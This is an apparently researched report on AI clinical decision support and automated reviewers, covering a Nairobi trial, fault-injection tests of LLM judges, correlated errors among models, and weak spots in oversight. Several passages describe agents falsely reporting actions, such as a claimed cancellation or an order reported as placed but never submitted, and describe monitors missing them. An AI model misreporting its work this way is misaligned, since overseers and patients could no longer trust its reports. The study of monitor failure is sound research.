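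*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the control group. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.) For the control group, AI Consult ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have raised.

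OpenAI funded the study and took part in its analysis and reporting. The researchers came mostly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI selected the 108 physicians who judged the quality of care. The physicians used written notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. Random assignment and blind rating make it harder for a sponsor's interests to affect the result, but a study by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence.

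### Fewer errors, with help from coaching

During the first month, clinicians had initial training but little encouragement after that, and many left red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches, tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with a red alert unresolved, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The table gives the relative reduction in errors in the AI group compared with the control group over the same period.

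| Type of error | First month | After active coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the later period, all four reductions were statistically significant, though the result for tests became borderline once the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. Coaching probably contributed to the improvement between periods, but Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its prompts.

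Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it. The benefit was large, but nearly half the visits in the AI group still included a treatment error.

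When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because they didn't know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference between the groups than to have created one.

A more serious concern is that the raters could judge only what the clinicians wrote down. AI Consult encouraged fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the control group. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer, the raters would see a better history even though the care hadn't changed. Fuller notes are a weaker explanation for the difference in treatment errors, since the raters also found fewer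 inappropriate medicines in the AI group.

### Patients' outcomes

Eight days after a visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt. In the AI group 3.8 per cent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234). Rates of unplanned return visits were also similar, at 6.0 and 6.2 per cent.

The study could have missed a modest health benefit from the tool, because it was too small and most primary care patients recover anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent, a trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and more to account for each clinician treating many patients. The Penda study had follow-up data for only about 39 per cent of patients, which left fewer than 8,000 in each group.

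Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Of the patients who were prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9 per cent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been satisfied because they were given a drug, even though they didn't need it.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven from the AI group and five from the control group, including one death in each group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. The tool had generated red alerts that might have helped both patients who died. One, a young adult with chest pain, was in the control group, and the clinician couldn't see the alerts. The other, an infant with low oxygen, was in the AI group. The infant died early in the study, when alerts did not display reliably, and it isn't clear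 whether the clinician saw them. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups or to rule out rare harm from the advice.

### What the next clinic trial should compare

Of the three studies, the Penda study provides the best evidence that review can improve care, but it can't isolate what caused the improvement. Clinicians in the AI group received alerts, coaching and feedback on their performance. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Some of the improvement might have come from clinicians slowing down and rereading the notes, regardless of the alerts' content.

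A control group could receive equivalent coaching and a plain reminder to recheck the notes at the same points in the visit. If clinicians with AI Consult still made fewer errors, the likely reason would be the content of its advice. To test whether looking for problems matters, another group could receive a neutral second opinion from GPT-4o instead.

The trial should also assign whole clinics to each version, because clinicians can learn from the reviewer and pass on what they learn. In the AI group, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. One clinician said better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without access to the tool. If those colleagues were in the control group, the study may have underestimated the benefit.

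## What automated reviewers miss and how often they raise false alarms

In the Nairobi study, physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so nobody could list exactly which errors AI Consult had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem with fault injection, in which they plant one known error in a copy of work they have checked and believe to be correct, then see whether the reviewer flags the copy.

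The method comes from software engineering, where programmers call it mutation testing. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) dates it back half a century, citing a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. To check how good a set of tests is, a programmer makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they would probably miss a real mistake of that kind too.

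When software testers change a program that passes all its tests, any new failure must come from the change. An AI reviewer's objection after a change is harder to attribute, because the reviewer might have objected to the original as well.

### Why sensitivity alone misleads

A reviewer that flags everything catches every planted error, so its sensitivity is 100 per cent. It is also useless. Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty copy with the correct original it came from:

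Δ = P(flag given faulty copy) − P(flag given correct original)

A reviewer that flags everything has a Δ of 0 (1 − 1), as does one that flips a coin (0.5 − 0.5). A perfect reviewer scores 1. For a set of n pairs, Δ is the difference between the number of pairs in which the reviewer flagged only the copy and the number in which it flagged only the original, with that difference divided by n.

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent followed the correct procedure, planted 300 faults in copies of its runs, and mixed the faulty runs with 100 correct ones. A small Llama model acting as reviewer flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its sensitivity was still 99 per cent and its F1 score 0.85, but its Δ was about zero. It also used only 15 different explanation texts across the 400 verdicts.

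A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Some faults did not change that reply, such as when the agent paid a refund without checking that the customer was entitled to one. Across four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct originals just as often because it was reading identical text, so these flags do not show that it detected the faults.

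When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the agent's reply. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The model checked all six steps, found no problems and approved the case.

### 416 errors in a simulated hospital record

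Neda Ghafouri applied the method to medicine in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, where rules and models together caught 97 per cent of planted faults. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Only three of those tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more in which a patient needed magnesium or potassium.

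Two AI agents attempted every task twice, and more than half of their 1,260 runs failed the benchmark's grader. A run could serve as a correct original only if it also passed a stricter rule-based checker, which confirmed details such as the patient's identity, the dose and any laboratory check required before an order. Ghafouri wrote scripted runs where the agents had produced no suitable ones. The final set had 193 originals, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts.

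She then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. Six openly available models reviewed the copies and the originals separately, without labels showing which was which. The table shows the average share of faulty copies the six models flagged when they had the full record of the agent's work, alongside the rule-based checker's results.

| Planted error | Copies | Six models, average | Rule-based checker |
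|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Order placed or left out against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |

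The checker caught none of the wrong codes and the models caught nearly all of them, which explains much of the benefit of combining the two. But the study does not fully measure the false alarms that come with the 97 per cent. Every original had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them, though it probably would raise some in a hospital.

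### What the reviewer has to see

Ghafouri also varied how much of the agent's work the models could read. These results are for models told to examine each step:

| What the model saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed it | Correct originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
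| Also the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the models saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty work from correct work. They flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs when asked more generally to judge whether the task was done correctly and safely. They did no better when the error had changed the answer. This makes sense because a wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to a reader who can't see the laboratory result.

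Adding data from the record system raised overall Δ by 0.39 and Δ for misreported values by 0.64. When the reviewer could see everything, overall Δ was 0.75. Rewording the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same, so a hospital would gain more from giving its reviewer access to the record than from refining the prompt.

The agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The study doesn't establish why, but an explanation that repeats a wrong number may make the number more convincing. The finding supports having a reviewer write down its objections before reading the drafter's reasoning.

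### The errors that got through

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a Δ of only 0.45 even when the models could see the true value. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts that wrongly called a run safe, the model noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but treated the error as unimportant. A majority vote caught 35 per cent of misreported values, fewer than the average model, because the models' errors overlapped.

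High sensitivity can make a reviewer look better than it is, as the skipped laboratory checks show. The models flagged 95 per cent of them, but the paper reports a Δ of 0.74 or lower for missing steps. These figures imply that the models also flagged at least 21 per cent of the correct originals for this kind of task, compared with 6 per cent of originals overall. Missing steps were harder to catch than wrong patients, doses or units, although Ghafouri had expected them to be easier.

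Medical training did not guarantee a better reviewer. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models caught all nine. Its overall Δ was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3, its general-purpose counterpart of the same size. Nine overdoses are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model is the safer choice. The critic that failed to help in Zhang and colleagues' simulated hospital visits was also built on MedGemma, which may have contributed to that result.

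The study was limited to one simulated record system and fairly short tasks. Ghafouri assigned levels of potential harm by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. Of the 34 originals with medication orders, 32 were scripts, which are probably tidier than an agent's real work. All six reviewers were open models, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi tested this on a small scale by letting a model run his support desk for 60 episodes. His rule-based checks found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too soon. A reviewer told to check each step flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved, and none of the planted faults ended that way.

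### How many warnings are true

A doctor who receives a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't answer that question without the prevalence of errors. If π is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If a reviewer has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, and 1 per cent of drafts are faulty, then among 10,000 drafts it flags 85 of the 100 faulty ones and 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 85 of its 382 warnings, or 22 per cent, are true. For the same reviewer, that share rises to 60 per cent if 5 per cent of drafts are faulty.

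These are the rounded figures for Gemma 3, one of the two models with the highest Δ in Ghafouri's study. The paper reports slightly higher shares for its strongest judge, 25 and 63 per cent. The difference is probably due to rounding, because five false alarms among 193 originals (2.6 per cent) would produce both numbers.

The next table applies the formula to all six models, using their rounded rates.

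| Model | Δ | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True warnings at 1% prevalence | True warnings at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% | 22% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% | 21% | 58% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% | 42% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% | 6% | 26% |

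gpt-oss 20B has only the second-lowest Δ, but its warnings are the most likely to be correct. Δ gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight, but at 1 per cent prevalence there are 99 correct drafts for every faulty one, so a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the share of warnings that are correct. gpt-oss 20B raises few false alarms but misses 29 per cent of the errors. A hospital could reasonably choose it for a busy clinic and choose gpt-oss 120B for a few high-risk drugs, where a pharmacist has time to read every objection.

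All these shares are less certain than they look. If Gemma 3 did raise five false alarms in 193, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. At 1 per cent prevalence, between one in eight and nearly one in two of its warnings would then be correct. Mohammadi similarly notes that his best reviewer, which raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent. In that case, only 55 per cent of its warnings would be correct at 5 per cent prevalence. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes hundreds or thousands of correct cases, but most published tests have focused on faulty ones.

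### Omissions

A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the record, but a missing warning leaves no text to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for clinical notes that AI scribes draft by listening to consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a good version and a flawed one. In 298 pairs, the flawed note was missing a fact from its proper place, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

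Eight versions of a reviewer each read the transcript and the note. A version's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, compared with 0 on the Δ scale. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Automated reviewers still missed most omissions when asked about them directly. Two versions gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was both accurate and complete. They flagged 40 and 42 per cent of notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of complete notes. Voting, rewording and automatic prompt improvement mostly made the reviewers flag all notes more or less often. People may not share this weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught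 omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so a way to catch them would be useful for clinical advice as well as for notes. In the method that helped, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step then checks whether each fact appears in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical one is missing. This caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in telling the paired notes apart, and checking each fact separately accounted for the rest.

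Both methods still missed most omissions. They did especially badly when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note: one caught none of 57 such cases and the other caught four. The fact-by-fact system was also worse than ordinary reviewers at catching invented facts, because an invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list. A hospital using it would need a second check for false statements.

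Ghafouri's models caught most skipped laboratory checks, which seems to contradict this finding. They probably did so because her tasks were short and followed a known order, which made the expected checks easy to predict. A clinical reviewer could get some of the same help from a list, made before it reads the draft, of the patient's allergies, kidney function, current medicines and necessary follow-up tests.

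Fox and colleagues use a reviewer of this general type in their production work, and it did poorly in their test, scoring 0.52 on omissions. The test's main weakness is that they built the omissions from transcripts, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that each one is a real fault in the note.

### From test cases to real notes

False-alarm rates rose when Fox and colleagues ran the same two methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The fact-by-fact system flagged 22.4 per cent of the notes with no verified error, up from 2.7 per cent in the test set. The single prompt flagged 44.2 per cent, up from 6.2 per cent. Both also caught more omissions (51.7 and 85.1 per cent, respectively), because real notes leave out more facts in general.

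About 15 per cent of the notes in the full collection had a verified omission. At that prevalence, the formula implies that 62 per cent of the fact-by-fact system's warnings would be correct at its test-set rates, but only 30 per cent at its rates on real notes. The researchers recovered some of the single prompt's lost performance by resetting its threshold, after which it caught 32.2 per cent of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. A hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

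Some of those false alarms may have been justified. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit of three scribe products that supplied the real notes. Two models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3 per cent of notes contained at least one failure. When the researchers repeated the review on a sample, changing only the instruction to make it more lenient, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

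A physician on the research team later read 21 of the upheld errors and agreed with 20. The same physician also read nine that the models had rated as important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine failures. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which faults should count. Before a hospital measures a reviewer's false-alarm rate, it has to decide what counts as a justified objection. For prescriptions, one workable rule would be to count an objection as justified if a pharmacist who read it would change the order.

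### Alert fatigue

False alarms take time to read, and people who see many unhelpful warnings may also begin to dismiss the useful ones. Researchers call this alert fatigue. Hospitals have dealt with it for decades in prescribing software that warns doctors about drug interactions.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90 per cent.

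If doctors treated an AI reviewer's warnings the same way, and dismissed true and false ones at the same rate, an override rate of 80 per cent would reduce the 85 errors caught in 10,000 drafts to 17. This is pessimistic, since doctors can often tell which warnings matter. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert. Some of the studies had asked experts to judge the overrides, and the experts considered between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. For drug interactions the range was even wider, from none to 95 per cent. A doctor may accept that two drugs interact and still prescribe both, with a plan to monitor the patient. An override is therefore only weak evidence that the warning was false or that the doctor was tired of warnings.

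*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two types of anticoagulant. The software raised some false alarms because it ignored facts about the individual patient, such as measurements of heart rhythm. An AI reviewer that reads the patient's record might avoid such false alarms, which is probably the best reason to expect doctors to take it more seriously than the older software.

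Warnings that are harder to ignore stop more prescriptions. In a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they applied to, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders stopped about 1 per cent. The hospital chose which problems belonged at each level, so the format alone doesn't explain the differences. A false mandatory alert holds up a prescription the patient needs, so a hospital should reserve that level for objections with a very low false-alarm rate.

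Even when doctors respond to warnings, patients may not benefit measurably. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated odds ratio was 0.86, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 1.34, so the results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or some harm.

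## Why a second reviewer can repeat the first one's error

A hospital can add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Safety engineers protect aircraft and power stations in a similar way, with several layers that would all have to fail before anyone got hurt. If two layers each fail one time in five, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only one time in 25. That calculation is wrong if a single cause can defeat both layers, as when two smoke alarms are on the same dead circuit.

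### How shared errors add up

For two reviewers, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of faulty drafts that each one misses. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both miss exactly the same drafts. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a faulty draft if their errors are independent, and the second is the added probability from shared errors. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faulty drafts, p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16.

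| Correlation (ρ) | Faulty drafts that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two reviewers each miss an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the second catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors the first misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves that fraction compared with uncorrelated reviewers, whatever the value of p.

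A drafter and its reviewer can share errors too. If the two models have the same blind spot, the reviewer is most likely to miss the mistakes the drafter makes, which are the only ones it needs to catch. Tests with planted faults can hide this problem because a researcher chose the faults, and they may differ from the drafter's own mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers tested the assumption that people working separately make independent errors long before hospitals had language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that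 decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and was told not to discuss the work with the others. Once a program had passed 200 entry tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

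Two people who have never met can have the same gap in their knowledge. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility.

The experiment covered one fairly short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

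In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many agents used the circle that passes through three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

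Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. About 32 per cent of the groups still failed on some cases. Those groups averaged around 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that voting left the same shared fault in nearly all of them.

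The risk that two reviewers make the same error matters particularly for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A hospital has the same problem with an error that kills one patient in a million, because it would need millions of cases to learn whether two reviewers both miss it.

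### Similar models

Language models from different companies probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87 per cent, on questions about Colombian law.

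These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation ρ measures how often both are wrong about the same question, whatever they answer. Giving the same wrong answer also matters for review, because a reviewer that would have chosen the same wrong drug as the drafter probably won't object, while one that would have chosen a different wrong drug still has a reason to.

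In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. Across 130 models, the more accurate models also made more similar mistakes.

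Two studies from 2026 report ρ itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On all three of the study's main datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. But the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

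Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two reviewers with that correlation each missed 20 per cent of faulty drafts, 13 per cent would get past both.

The estimate of ρ is rough, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs of answers. Some of the official labels may also be wrong, and three good judges who all disagreed with a wrong label would appear to share an error. None of these studies tested clinical review, so a hospital can't adopt their values directly, but the results do make it implausible to start by assuming that ρ is zero.

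Agreement among correlated judges is still useful evidence that they are right, though much weaker than the same agreement among independent judges. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the majority vote overall. In the simulated hospital visits run by Zhang and colleagues, one model's repeated diagnoses were nearly always right when they closely matched.

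### The same evidence

Using a different model as the second reviewer doesn't help if both models rely on the same wrong document. For *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 hospital cases and gave 21 models two versions of a guideline excerpt for each one. One version was authentic, and the other contained a single deliberate change, such as a missing drug warning, a wrong dose or an invented citation. The models had to choose the more trustworthy version. They picked the altered one in 40.6 per cent of 10,500 choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

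The models picked whichever excerpt came first about 73 per cent of the time. They were right in 82.3 per cent of choices when the authentic version came first and in 36.7 per cent when it came second. If a drafter and a reviewer received the same search results in the same order, this bias would push both towards the same document.

In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent. A reviewer in a hospital would usually have a harder task, because it would see the altered guideline without an authentic copy to compare it with. But it could refuse to rely on a suspicious source, whereas these models had to choose one.

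The study, a preprint, tested each model alone, so it doesn't measure how often a drafter and a reviewer would accept the same altered guideline. No clinicians attempted the task. The results for individual kinds of alteration are unreliable because their counts total 12,002, which is more than the number of choices made.

Most hospitals are more likely to have an outdated guideline than a sabotaged one, but the effect on review is similar. Suppose the hospital's drug reference omits the relevant interaction for 5 per cent of dangerous prescriptions. Reviewers who depend entirely on that reference will all miss those prescriptions, however many reviewers there are. Likewise, if nobody entered the 86-year-old's warfarin in her list of medicines, both the drafter and the reviewer could approve the antibiotic that might make her bleed.

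### Pressure to agree

Reviewers that start with different opinions can abandon them during discussion. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for this in six published systems in which models play medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, used another model to check 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure.

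| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated its first view instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| The system gave weight to an agent's title instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent playing a radiologist correctly identified the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain as enlarged, but two other agents called them normal and the system went with the majority. The system could also favor one agent over the majority because of its title. In another case, two specialist agents kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the system switched to the answer from the agent labelled "Radiology".

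Correct minorities lost more often as discussion continued. The rate was below 4 per cent in the first round and 17 to 19 per cent in the second and third. Longer discussion may have increased the pressure to conform, but difficult cases are probably also more likely to reach a third round.

The 98.4 per cent figure overstates the problem because it includes repetition of correct views, which does no harm. Medical experts also checked 200 of the failures that the auditing model had flagged and rejected 48 of them. A shared wrong answer at the end of a discussion doesn't prove that one agent gave in to another, because similar models might have reached it separately.

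In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated consultations in which separate copies of GPT-4.1 played the doctor, the patient and a specialist. Another copy stood in for a human adviser and suggested a right or wrong area of medicine to the doctor when the doctor's diagnosis was changing sharply.

In the main test of 50 cases, the doctor got 50 per cent of diagnoses right without a suggestion and 48 per cent after a wrong one, a difference of one patient. A correct suggestion with reasons raised accuracy to 60 per cent. In a separate test of 25 cases, accuracy fell from 60 per cent to 32 per cent when a wrong suggestion came while the doctor was talking to the patient, although the abstract gives the largest fall as 6 per cent. These samples are too small to estimate reliably how much wrong suggestions reduce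 accuracy.

The details also suggest that the agents did not simply defer to one another. After a wrong suggestion, the doctor and specialist disagreed more often, and the doctor ordered more tests. After a correct one, the doctor was more likely to finish early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. The study therefore provides some evidence that a hint can mislead a model, but very little that the second model then repeats the error.

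### Devil's advocates and second nurses

People have tried to prevent false agreement by assigning someone to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared group members who were told to argue a minority view with members who really held it. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of assigned advocate tested.

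A model told to find fault is more like the assigned devil's advocate. The closest thing to a real dissenter would be a second model that works on the case alone and reaches a different recommendation. But the comparison with people is limited, because Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas that groups produced rather than the errors they caught, and language models may not respond to dissent as students do.

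Hospitals have used second checks for much longer, and many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. In *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines*, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say whether the practice works. One trial in their review recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29 per cent. In *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) also found too little evidence that a double check prevents more errors than a single one.

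A second nurse may still help even though the evidence of benefit is weak. Studies of rare errors need a great many doses, and nurses may not carry out the checks as the rules require. For example, if the first nurse holds up a syringe and says "five milligrams, yes?", the second nurse hears the answer before doing the calculation. An AI reviewer that starts by reading a confident draft has much the same problem.

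### Which remedies researchers have tested

Using a different model as reviewer is the best-tested way to reduce shared errors, but the gains have been small. In the NOHARM study, having a model review another model's work instead of its own raised scores by 2.6 percentage points. In Ghafouri's study of planted errors, combining six judges raised Δ to only about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Using a model from a different company may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models.

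A leading model paired with a small, openly available one had a much lower correlation of 0.07, but the small models were wrong far more often. When choosing the better of two answers, their average error rate was 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The next table applies the joint-miss formula to these rates.

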